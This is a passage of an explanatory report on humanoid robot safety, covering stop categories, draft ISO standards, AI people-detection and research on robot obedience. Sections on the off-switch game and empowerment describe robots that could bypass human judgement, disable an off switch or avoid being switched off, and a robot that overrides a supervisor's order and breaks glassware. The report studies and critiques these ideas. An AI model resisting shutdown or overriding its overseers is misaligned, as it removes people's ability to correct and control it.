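| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | Stands ready to move | Stands for as long as it can balance |

The ordinary safe state for a robot arm is to have its joints locked and its power off. IEEE warns that a humanoid in this state may still be unsafe, because engineers must assume that a locked pose is unstable. A robot that locked its joints halfway through a step would fall over.

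A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, still carries risks. People nearby depend on the balance software continuing to work. The robot may also have to take a step or swing its arms to stay upright, and could hit someone standing close. Most safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards, which is easy to achieve with a wheeled robot but much harder with a legged one.

Agility Robotics' third-generation Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Agility next put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which let it come to a controlled stop before losing power, even when communication failed. The company still did not consider this enough to guarantee the safety of people around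 the robot, and kept Digit behind barriers.

The onboard controller provides functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). This reliability grade allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers demonstrate it by analysing the parts and how they fail, because demonstrating it through operation would take too long. By the statistical rule used earlier for Agility's clean record, a fleet would need to run three million hours without a dangerous failure to support the claim, and Agility has logged 65,000.

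Failures per hour are a poor measure of whether a robot can keep its balance. A humanoid may topple when a worker backs into it even though every part worked as designed, because the push was too strong. IEEE therefore wants makers to measure how often a robot stays upright or recovers under defined pushes, loads and floor conditions. The study group lists possible tests, such as pulling a robot that stands on a slope or destabilising it on purpose to see how it falls, but none of them had a standard method when the group published its report in 2025.

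### Digit 5: avoid, stop or sit

Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, can respond to a nearby person by walking around them, stopping, or sitting down. According to techAU, several sensors and an AI system detect people, lights and sounds signal what the robot is about to do, and a separate safety controller triggers a response if someone gets too close.

Sitting is the unusual one, and the physics of falling explains why Agility chose it. A fall can release energy equal to the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. For the 129 kg Digit 5, this is about 1,140 joules when standing, assuming as before that its centre of mass is 0.9 metres high. If sitting lowers the centre of mass to 0.5 metres, which is also an assumption, the energy drops to about 630 joules. Both figures are upper limits, because a fallen robot's centre of mass is still above the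 floor.

On these assumptions, sitting removes about 45% of the energy. The remainder is still more than four times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres a second, so a seated Digit that tipped onto someone's leg could do real damage. A 22.7 kg tote, the robot's maximum load, adds about 270 joules when held at a height of 1.2 metres.

The larger gain may be that a seated robot is less likely to fall. If it rests on a broad base in a pose that holds without power, the safety controller can complete a category 1 stop by cutting the power, as it would on a wheeled robot. A seated robot also reaches less far if it tips over.

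As an example of how a maker might define a safe region, the IEEE report suggests a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in its direction of travel. For Digit 5, that radius is 1.81 metres. The example wheeled robot could shrink its gap to 1.03 metres by slowing to a crawl, but the humanoid would need 1.81 metres even when standing still. Two people could not pass on either side of it in an ordinary aisle. The study group also suggests that a robot should adopt a stance from which it would fall away from the nearest person, which is sensible when only one person is nearby but may be impossible when there are two.

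Sitting also takes time. Suppose Digit has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and then needs two seconds to stop and sit. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.5 metres in that time, so the robot would have to begin responding while they were at least that far away. If it sat down for everyone who came that close, it would get little work done, which is presumably why it can also walk round people or just stop.

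Digit 5 has yet to prove any of this in customers' buildings. techAU notes that the robot still has to ship, obtain certification and do the work at volume. Its safety case will depend on details such as how quickly it sits and whether it can sit while holding a full tote.

### A controlled collapse, or no legs

The two-legged 4NE1, made by the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 80 kg (176 pounds). If the robot detects a fault, such as a knee that no longer responds, it first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", as the company's founder, David Reger, put it to Mint.

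A robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres would still release about 700 joules in such a collapse. But the energy goes straight down, so a person standing a metre away should be out of reach, whereas a rigid fall could hit someone nearly two metres away. A hand or foot under the robot would not be protected. The description also comes from the founder, and a robot with a failed knee may not fold as neatly as one demonstrating the manoeuvre.

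A legged robot working without a fence should be able to both sit and collapse, because the two deal with different problems. Digit sits when a person is near and its legs still work. Neura's robot collapses when something has broken, whether or not anyone is near. Sitting is not a good way to deal with a seized knee, but a robot that could only collapse would stay at its full height beside people until something went wrong.

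Other makers avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, mounts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint. That is true for a loss of power, the main danger with legs, but a wheeled robot can still tip over if it holds a heavy object too far out. Part 1 of R15.08 includes ways to check for this. Dexmate's arms can reach items on warehouse racks, so the company needs to check the robot's stability with the arms fully extended and carrying a full load.

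Some wheeled robots also fall over when they lose power, because they balance on only two wheels. For a warehouse with flat floors and wide aisles, a broad base with a low centre of mass is the safer choice today, and the buyer should have a specific reason for wanting legs, such as stairs or a gap too narrow for a broad base.

### Standards in draft, and what operators must do meanwhile

No published standard yet deals properly with robots that balance. According to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a proposal for a new standard published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industry. IEEE found that Part 1 of R15.08 does not exclude robots with legs. But its stability rules cover only a load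 that tips the robot over, not a robot that has to balance at every step.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. This means the committee was reviewing it and the text could still change. It will cover any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels it has.

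In February 2026, ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave May 2028 as the target for publishing the ISO humanoid safety standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, and Franklin called the 36-month schedule fast for this kind of work. Mint also reported mid-2028.

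The standard has two large gaps. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a hospital corridor full of visitors. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. Many humanoids still need a remote driver for part of their work, so a robot that switches between driver and software could presumably move in and out of the standard's scope several times a day. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular applications, is to follow. ISO is also preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots that stay upright by themselves. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* lists that standard as a working draft, an earlier stage than the first standard has reached, and leaves driverless trucks to ISO 3691-4.

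American experts are writing a technical report, R15.108, on the same kind of balancing robot. Agility was still contributing to it in September 2026, according to techAU. If the dates hold, Digit 5 will be generally available by the end of 2027, some months before the international standard. A careful maker can assess risks that no standard yet lists, so Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, went too far in arguing that companies would not be able to deploy humanoids safely among people until the standards were ready. But customers will have less to check the maker's claims against, and Agility is helping to write the rules by which others will later judge its robot. Picking suitable clauses from several older standards would not fill the gap. IEEE warns against using safety standards "à la carte", since each clause rests on assumptions about the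 kind of machine.

ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) describes R15.08-3, a current standard that gives guidance to companies that use mobile robots. It emphasises safe use, risk assessment and managing change over the whole life of the equipment, including changes to the robot's application and to the place where it works.

The second kind of change is easy to miss because the robot itself stays the same. Under Part 1, the maker documents the environment for which the robot is acceptably safe. Part 3 concerns the current environment, which becomes less like the documented one as the site changes. Suppose a manager adds a rack at the picker's corner, so that the robot's scanner detects her at two metres instead of four. A speed of 1.5 metres a second, which was safe on the example's figures, is now far too high. The operator should repeat the risk assessment, then either lower the limit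 to 0.88 metres a second or move the rack. Wet floors, heavier totes and new visitor routes can have similar effects.

### Whether AI may decide that a person is there

Engineers disagree about whether an AI model that recognises people may be part of the safety function, meaning the chain of sensor, controller and brake that must work to prevent injuries. In the traditional arrangement, the main software can use any AI to navigate, but a simple scanner and a separate controller stop the robot for any object without using AI. Michael Bearman defends this separation in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026).

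The case for separation is that engineers can examine a simple system completely. A scanner measures a distance and the controller compares it with a limit, so only a few things can go wrong. Engineers cannot list every way an image-recognition model might fail. It may recognise thousands of people correctly and then miss one crouching behind a trolley in a reflective vest. Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, an opinion piece, adds that lighting can change, something can block a sensor, or a software update can alter behaviour that operators thought they understood.

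Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models, takes the opposite view. Amit Goel, one of its senior directors for robotics, told Mint that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" have to exchange information often and with far more context. Nvidia's system interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe. Samuel Reeves of Fort Robotics, which makes safety controllers, wants the robot to recognise a person and their position and pose with enough confidence to base safety decisions on this. Sensors on the walls can supply some of that information, including from round corners where the robot can't see.

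Both companies sell such systems, but they have a point about legged robots. On a wheeled robot, the separate controller can simply cut the power. On a humanoid, it has to trigger a controlled stop or a sit, which only the balance software can carry out, so complex software becomes part of the safety function. IEEE similarly treats the actions that keep a robot balanced as part of its safety system.

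A plain laser scanner can trigger the robot to sit down when people are near, so AI doesn't have to detect them. But the scanner can't distinguish a picker from a pallet, so the robot would sit down for both. The main benefit of AI detection is fewer needless stops, which is valuable to an employer but improves output rather than safety.

Safety therefore depends heavily on which decisions the model may make. If it may only add caution, for example by slowing the robot earlier because someone is carrying a tray, a person it misses still has the scanner's protection. This arrangement is easy to defend with today's technology. Much better evidence is needed if the model may also remove caution, by signalling to the controller that an object is not a person and the robot can keep going, because a miss can then injure someone.

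If a robot meets 20 people an hour and its makers want fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours, the limit for performance level d, the model must miss fewer than one person in 20 million. According to IEEE, existing standards are far from defining a target success rate for identifying people nearby, so makers have to choose their own figure and persuade an assessor that it is good enough.

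Digit 5 combines the two approaches. It has a separate safety controller, but Agility Robotics also uses Nvidia's IGX Thor computer to run what it calls "safe human detection functions" on board. The company plans to measure how well its AI models perform, detect when they fail, and monitor them after delivery. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in safety functions. These aims are reasonable, but they don't show what the robot will do when the model misses someone. Before taking down a fence, an operator should ask the maker to show that the robot still stops or sits in time with its AI detection switched off. If it doesn't, the operator should ask for the measured miss rate and the test conditions.

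## Obedience: whose orders a robot follows, and when it should refuse

A robot keeps its distance and stops for people without being told, but staff also give it orders by pressing a button, tapping a tablet or, with some humanoids, speaking. The best-known rule for how a robot should treat an order comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in a 1942 story, "Runaround", according to *The Three Laws of Neurorobotics*, a review of rehabilitation robots. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human beings unless an order conflicts with the first. The third requires it to protect itself as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two.

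An employer could not use the second law as it stands, because it gives all people the same authority. A delivery driver could order a robot to leave the job its supervisor had given it. If two pickers gave opposite orders, the robot would have to obey both.

In 2010, a group of people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social sciences met in Britain and drafted the Principles of Robotics as an alternative to Asimov's laws. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Principles of robotics* that Asimov's laws don't work in practice, because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an instruction means. Their main objection is that a robot is a tool, so any law must apply to the people who design, sell and use it. One of their five rules makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents. Another requires that people be able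 to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. The British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, incorporates the principles.

Boden and colleagues are right about responsibility. Their rules establish who must decide beforehand whose orders a robot follows, though not which of two shouting pickers it should obey. Duties on the maker and the operator replace the rule that "a robot must obey". The maker must build a stop that works and a way to check who is giving an order, and the operator must decide whose orders count. If a robot runs over someone's foot because a passer-by told it to move, investigators should ask why the operator let passers-by give it orders.

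### Three things called obedience

People use "obedience" for three kinds of behaviour that need different rules.

| Kind of obedience | Example | Who should be able to give the order | Cost of obeying a mistaken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on demand | A picker presses the red button | Anyone | Lost time, if the robot is stable once it stops |
| Doing tasks as told | "Take these totes to packing" | Staff whom the operator has chosen | Anything from a wasted trip to an injury |
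| Keeping standing rules | "No faster than 0.5 metres a second near the loading dock" | The site manager, within the maker's limits | A hazard or a bottleneck that lasts until someone changes the rule |

Obeying a person's order can conflict with obeying a rule set earlier. If a supervisor tells a robot to exceed the speed limit as it passes the loading dock, the robot has to disobey either her or the manager who set the limit. An article in The Conversation about robots that refuse orders concludes that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey". Buyers should therefore ask a robot's maker about each kind of obedience separately.

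A robot can sensibly put orders to stop first, standing rules second and tasks third. Standing rules come before tasks because a manager who sets a speed limit has time to think about it and perhaps to consult the installer, while a supervisor who tells a robot to exceed it may be hurrying because a lorry is late. If the limit is wrong, someone with the authority to change it should change it for every robot on the site.

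### Why anyone may stop a robot but only some people may start it

The first person to notice a danger may be a visitor, an agency worker on a first shift, or the person whose foot is under the wheel. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres in the two seconds it might need to check that person's authority by reading a badge.

Obeying a mistaken order to stop also costs little. In the Ohio compensation records, claims for permanent disability averaged about $678,000 each. If a needless stop costs $5 in lost work, which is a guess, about 135,000 of them would cost as much as one such claim.

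Starting a robot is different because a mistake can hurt someone immediately, as in the many recorded accidents where a machine moved unexpectedly. Whoever restarts a robot needs training and a view of it, whatever their rank. A manager on the telephone, for example, can't see the floor, even though they outrank the picker. An order that redirects a moving robot is similarly risky because it brings the robot to people who weren't expecting it.

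The same reasoning applies to spoken orders in a noisy building. A robot can safely react to anything that sounds like "stop", because mishearing wastes only a few seconds, but it should ask for confirmation before acting on something that sounds like "go".

If everyone can stop the robots, some people will press the button as a joke or because a robot annoys them. The operator can record where and when people stop the robots and deal with the cause, which may well be a robot that passes too close to someone's bench. That is a better remedy than restricting who can use the button. Before everyone is allowed to stop a legged robot, its maker has to provide a stop that doesn't make it fall, or a visitor who presses the button could bring it down on someone.

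### Five conditions for accepting an order

Orders to do a task need more checking. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before accepting one:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it, both normally and at this moment?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now, given its other goals?
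4. Social role: does the speaker's role oblige the robot to do it?
5. Permissibility: would doing it break a rule about what is right or allowed?

Most earlier systems could refuse an order only when they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz added rules about the role of the person giving the order and whether the order is permissible. Their robot adopts a goal if that person's role obliges it to and no principle permits it to decline. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can set certain goals. In a warehouse, for example, a supervisor might send a robot to another aisle, but only an administrator could change its standing rules. The robot may decline any order that could harm someone, including itself.

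They demonstrated the rules on a Nao, a small humanoid, which stood facing the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead and it refused, giving that reason. The person repeated the order and the robot refused again, this time saying that walking forward was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it, and it walked forward. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this swaps Asimov's second and third laws, because the robot puts its own safety before an order. The swap is reasonable for an employer, because a robot that drives off a loading dock is expensive and may injure someone below.

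The promise is more worrying, because the robot had no way to check it. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes a stricter robot. It refuses to walk backwards because it has no rear sensors. When the person assures it that the area behind is safe, it still refuses, on the grounds that it doesn't trust them. The paper's robots first check whether the speaker is authorised, then whether the action is possible, whether they are obliged or permitted to do it, and whether it conforms to the norms they must follow.

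Trust in the person giving an order is a poor test of whether a robot should obey it, since even a trusted supervisor can overlook a kneeling technician. A safer rule is that the robot should become more careful when anyone tells it to, but less careful only when its own sensors, or a procedure such as having a trained person check the area, show that it is safe.

Both papers describe staged demonstrations, and neither gives error rates. Briggs and Scheutz call theirs a proof of concept, and they wrote by hand the part that looks up reasons for a refusal. The five conditions are a useful checklist for makers and operators, whether or not a robot can reason through them.

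### Four orders on a working floor

Suppose a supervisor tells a humanoid to push a pallet forward while a technician is kneeling behind it. The robot knows how to push, is able to, has nothing more urgent to do and takes orders from her, so the order fails only on permissibility. The robot should refuse and tell her that somebody is behind the pallet, because she probably can't see him. If she answers that he has left, it should look again. The Conversation describes similar orders that are dangerous only because a person or animal is in the way, such as telling a car to reverse when a dog is asleep behind it, or telling a kitchen robot to lift a knife and walk forward when a chef is standing in front of it.

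The robot refuses only if it detects the technician. If the pallet also hides him from its cameras, the order passes all five conditions and the robot pushes. The operator therefore needs a standing rule for blind spots, for example that no robot pushes a pallet unless a sensor or a person has a view of the far side.

In another case, one picker tells the robot to take its totes to packing and a second picker tells it to take them to returns. The obstacles to obeying are now timing and role. Briggs and Scheutz's rules would oblige the robot to obey two supervisors with equal authority, but they don't include a way to choose between conflicting orders. It is better for the robot to keep the first order until the person who gave it, or someone senior to both pickers, changes it. If it always followed the latest order, it would change direction with each new one. The robot should tell the second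 picker whose order it is following, so that the two pickers can settle the conflict. It should stop if either of them says "stop".

A robot should usually refuse a visitor's order because the visitor's role gives them no authority over it. When a patient's relative asks a hospital delivery robot to carry a suitcase, the robot should decline and direct them to a member of staff. But if the relative tells it that there is water on the floor round the corner, the robot should slow down or take another route. Scheutz and colleagues give the example of a shopping robot in a supermarket, which need not follow a stranger to their car but should listen if the stranger says an aisle is blocked. The stranger has no authority in either case, but the warning is useful information, and the robot loses little by acting on it even if it is false.

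To apply any rule about roles, the robot has to know who is giving the order. A tablet login identifies the person fairly well, but a voice in a noisy corridor doesn't, and anyone can wear a high-visibility vest. Operators would do better to have the robot accept task orders through a channel that identifies the sender, and to limit spoken orders from strangers to stopping, waiting and moving aside.

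In the last case, a humanoid is holding a 20 kg tote at chest height when a worker shouts "stop". The robot should obey at once, without checking the five conditions, but its maker has to decide beforehand what "stop" means for a robot holding a load. If the motors lose power immediately, the tote drops and a legged robot may fall with it. Lowering the tote could crush a hand underneath, which may be why the worker shouted. The best default is probably to hold still with the motors on, then let a trained person who can see the tote choose whether to lower it, raise it or move the robot back. If the robot can't keep holding the tote safely, it needs a planned way to set it down.

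How the robot words a refusal also matters, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue. If the robot in the pallet case said "I can't do that", the supervisor would look for a fault in the robot while the technician stayed where he was.

### Why an uncertain robot gains by deferring

So far, people have written the rules about whom to obey. Some researchers have asked whether a robot that works out for itself what to do would have a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple mathematical model of a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is.

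The robot moves first and has three options. It can carry out its plan at once, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to press the off switch. A person who judges perfectly presses the switch only if the plan would make things worse. Waiting for such a person avoids the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so the robot never loses by it, and gains if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

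The paper measures the robot's incentive to wait as:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

- U is what the plan is worth to the person. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
- π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead with a plan of that worth.
- E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible.

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. If Δ is positive, the robot does best by waiting.

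This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain what the person wants, any chance that the person will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass them. The result also depends on the person's judgement. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

A robot that is too unsure can't tell which plans are worth proposing and becomes less useful, so makers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. In the model, usefulness falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. A humanoid has far more than a cart, so it may be harder to design a humanoid that is both useful and willing to accept correction.

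### A worked example

Suppose a robot could move a pallet that is blocking an aisle. Moving it is worth +10 if the pallet is only in the way and −20 if it is propping up a leaning stack, and the robot can't tell which. Leaving the pallet alone is worth zero.

If both possibilities are equally likely, moving the pallet at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average. If the robot first asks a supervisor who always judges correctly, it moves the pallet only in the good case, and the average is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If she is wrong 20% of the time, she allows 80% of the good moves and 20% of the bad ones, and the average falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.

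| Chance that moving the pallet is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |

When a move has a 90% chance of being good, the robot does slightly better by acting than by asking the supervisor who errs, because there are few bad moves for her to catch and her mistakes mostly block good ones. Acting becomes better than asking at about 89%. When the chance is below one in three, the robot does best to leave the pallet alone without asking.

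The size of the possible harm changes the result a great deal. If the stack could fall on someone and the bad outcome is worth −200, acting at once at 90% is worth −11, while asking the same supervisor is worth 3.2. If the harm is −20 again but the robot puts the chance at 90% when it is really 80%, the robot acts and gets 4 on average, when asking would have been worth 5.6.

### When the robot knows too little to disobey

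*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who sometimes gives a robot the wrong order. One robot in the model follows every order. Another uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if it differs from the latest order.

A robot that acts on its own estimate of a person's preferences can provably do better than one that always obeys, if the person is less than perfectly rational and the robot's model of human preferences is correct. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, since a robot that follows every order can do no better than the orders it receives. As it learns more, it ends up following only the orders that are the best choice.

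In practice, a robot's model of what people want will be incomplete. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model lacked some of the features that determine an action's value. It disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

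A warehouse robot might, for example, choose routes by distance and time but not account for vibration. A supervisor tells it to take the long way round because the short route crosses a rough floor joint that cracks glassware. The robot correctly calculates that the short route is best for someone who cares only about distance and time, so it treats the order as a mistake, takes the short route and breaks the glasses.

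Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice such gaps. During a trial period, it obeys every order and checks how often its own method would have agreed with an order if that order had been the first it received. One version of their robot should agree nearly every time, because almost any single order makes sense for some set of preferences. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the performance of the robot with missing features and did not reduce the others' performance in the long run. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

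On ordinary tasks, a robot should be reluctant to refuse an order just because its own plan seems better. Following the order may waste a minute on a needlessly long route, but overruling a supervisor may break something only she knows about. The robot should readily refuse when obeying would be dangerous, as with an order to push a pallet towards a technician.

### What the models leave out on a shop floor

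Both models are mathematics and simulation, and "robot" in them means any autonomous system. Neither paper tests a machine among people.

The pallet example assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to misjudge a good move and a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use a more favourable assumption, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and errors, calls the original's assumptions typically unrealistic. On a shop floor, people may well make more mistakes when more is at stake. The supervisor can't see the technician behind the pallet, so she approves the push when it does the most harm. If she approves every move, asking her at even odds is worth −5, the same as not asking.

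Waiting for an answer also takes time. At even odds, asking the supervisor who errs is worth 2, so if the delay loses more than that, the robot should leave the pallet alone. And someone who gets 200 requests a shift will probably start approving them without looking, which raises the error rate used in this calculation. It makes sense for the robot to ask only when the answer could prevent real damage.

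The person who gives the order is often not the person at risk. The models of robot obedience assume a single human, whose interests the robot serves. In a warehouse, a supervisor may want an aisle cleared while a technician wants to avoid injury. If the robot added their interests together, it could endanger the technician whenever doing so saved enough time. Employers have a legal duty to protect the technician, which they can't set aside to save time.

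Switching off has a value of zero in the off-switch game, but stopping a legged robot in mid-stride can hurt someone. The game also lasts only one round, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from that person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable its switch, learn more and then decide.

A site should not let a robot ignore a stop command because it calculates that acting is worth slightly more than waiting. The emergency stop and the safety controller have to work whatever the robot calculates. Models that compare these values are more useful for decisions about tasks, where they give makers a reason to have a robot ask a person when it is unsure and the person can see something it can't.

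### Empowerment, an alternative to obeying orders

Rules about obedience assume that the robot understands the order. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) doubt that robots can reliably interpret words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They propose that a robot should instead keep options open for itself and the people near it, using a quantity they call empowerment.

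Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it later perceives, whatever it actually does. Formally, it is the channel capacity between the agent's possible actions over the next few steps and its later sensor readings, meaning the most information the actions could carry to the sensors. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

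If a picker can reach eight different spots in her next three steps, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a robot parks across the aisle and leaves her only two spots, her empowerment falls to 1 bit, and if the robot pins her against a rack so she can't move, it falls to zero. A robot that tries to keep her empowerment high will stay out of her way and avoid trapping her, without needing a rule about aisles or an order to move.

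According to *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), a University of Hertfordshire press release, the aim is for the robot to keep itself working, do the same for a human partner, and stay close and follow the partner's lead. These aims correspond roughly to Asimov's third, first and second laws. Salge also says that stopping, the usual response, is sometimes wrong. A robot that halts when it meets resistance may be blocking somebody's escape route, and would do better to move. Salge and Polani similarly argue in their paper that using the "kill switch" can cause harm if the robot is in the middle of a vital job.

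Empowerment conflicts with stopping on demand. A robot that is switched off can't affect anything, so a robot that valued its own empowerment above all would have a reason to avoid the off switch. Makers would have to put a person's stop command ahead of empowerment. Salge and Polani treat these properties as secondary to the robot's main job and don't claim that the properties are a complete ethics.

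The measure also counts options regardless of their value. Over three steps, the space under a raised load counts as one more place the picker can go. Over a longer period, the calculation would include the chance that the load falls and leaves her unable to move, but the robot would have to predict much further ahead. With five pickers in the aisle, moving aside for one may block another, so the robot again needs a rule about who comes first. The press release suggests that a robot might even block a person from stepping into danger, which would be welcome if the danger is real but would wrongly obstruct the worker if it isn't.

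Salge and Polani tested the idea in proof-of-principle scenarios and left its full use on robots to future work. On a warehouse floor, it would be most practical as a penalty in the route planner for boxing people in. A mobile robot could then choose a better place to wait even if it understood no language.

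## Written rules for robots run by AI models

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. A robot run by an AI model can now take Asimov's laws, or an employer's own rules, as ordinary text, but it is much less certain that the robot will follow them when it is handling objects.

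### From a sentence to a movement

A language model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can answer questions about what a camera shows. A vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction, and produces the motor commands a robot needs to move.

According to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's latest system for robots uses the last two kinds. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches the room, talks to people and divides a job into steps. The action model, Gemini Robotics 2, carries out each step and can control a whole humanoid. According to Hansen and Xu (2026) in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers set up the action model as a "tool" that the reasoning model can call when a step requires movement. In other designs, one model writes a short program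 for the robot or directly chooses positions for its gripper.

Suppose a worker tells a humanoid to move three boxes from a bench to a trolley. One is empty, one holds paper, and the smallest is full of steel bolts and weighs 25 kg. The robot has a written rule to lift up to 10 kg with one arm, use both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and leave anything heavier.

1. The reasoning model receives the order, a camera image and the rule.
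2. It finds the three boxes and guesses their weights from how they look. Because the box of bolts is small, it guesses 5 kg.
3. It plans to lift that box with one arm, which the rule allows for 5 kg.
4. It calls the action model with a short instruction, such as "pick up the small box with the left arm".
5. The action model turns the instruction and the camera images into motor commands, and the arm starts to lift.

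The reasoning model followed the rule but got the weight wrong. The action model received only the short instruction, so it had no rule to apply. This is a weakness of dividing the work between two models, because the action model also decides how the arm travels. A site's rule against swinging loads over people's hands, for example, may reach only the reasoning model.

### Prompt, training or check

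The simplest place for a written rule is the prompt, the text that a model receives along with each request. *SafeRelBench*, a 2026 test of AI models that plan robot tasks, includes a prompt that tells the model to consider possible hazards and write a caution next to each action. For a small box of bolts, the model might write "lift the small box" with the caution "the box may be heavy". But the caution is only text, so the arm will still lift the box unless other software acts on the caution. A manager can change a prompt in a minute, but can introduce a mistake just as quickly.

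Developers can also train a model to apply rules. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained one to list every object in an image and mark whether each satisfies a given rule before answering. A model trained this way would have to write down that the small box is light enough, so an investigator could later find the mistake. But an operator usually can't retrain the model and depends on the maker to do it.

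The third option is to check each proposed step before the robot carries it out. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several systems that do this. One, Safety Chip, checks actions against rules about the order of events, such as not entering a cold store until someone has opened the door. It blocks an action that breaks a rule and prompts the model for another plan. RoboSafe also checks the robot's recent history, and either blocks the action or triggers a new plan.

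A second model that checks the plan to lift the box of bolts may make the same mistake, because it sees the same small box. A force sensor in the arm would detect the weight as soon as the lift began, and a simple limit could then stop the lift. Where a sensor can measure what a rule is about, it makes sense to enforce the rule with the sensor as well.

### AutoRT's handwritten constitution

In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system for gathering robot training data, with what it called a "Robot Constitution". AutoRT used a vision-language model and a language model to understand its surroundings and choose tasks for robots, according to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'*. Asimov's laws inspired the constitution, which included instructions to avoid tasks involving sharp objects or electrical appliances.

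The developers used other safeguards besides the written constitution. The robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a set limit, and people could switch them off with a physical button, according to OODA Loop, a technology news outlet. Over seven months, 53 robots carried out more than 77,000 trials in four office buildings. These trials don't show that the constitution worked, because people steered some of the robots remotely and others followed a script.

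Google DeepMind staff wrote the AutoRT constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, considered this a limitation because nobody can think of every rare situation beforehand.

### Rules made from images and injury reports

To cover more of those situations, Sermanet and colleagues had AI models invent them. They started with pictures from robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the new picture. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and a rule to prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Sermanet and colleagues compare the process to nightmares, which may help people rehearse for rare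 dangers.

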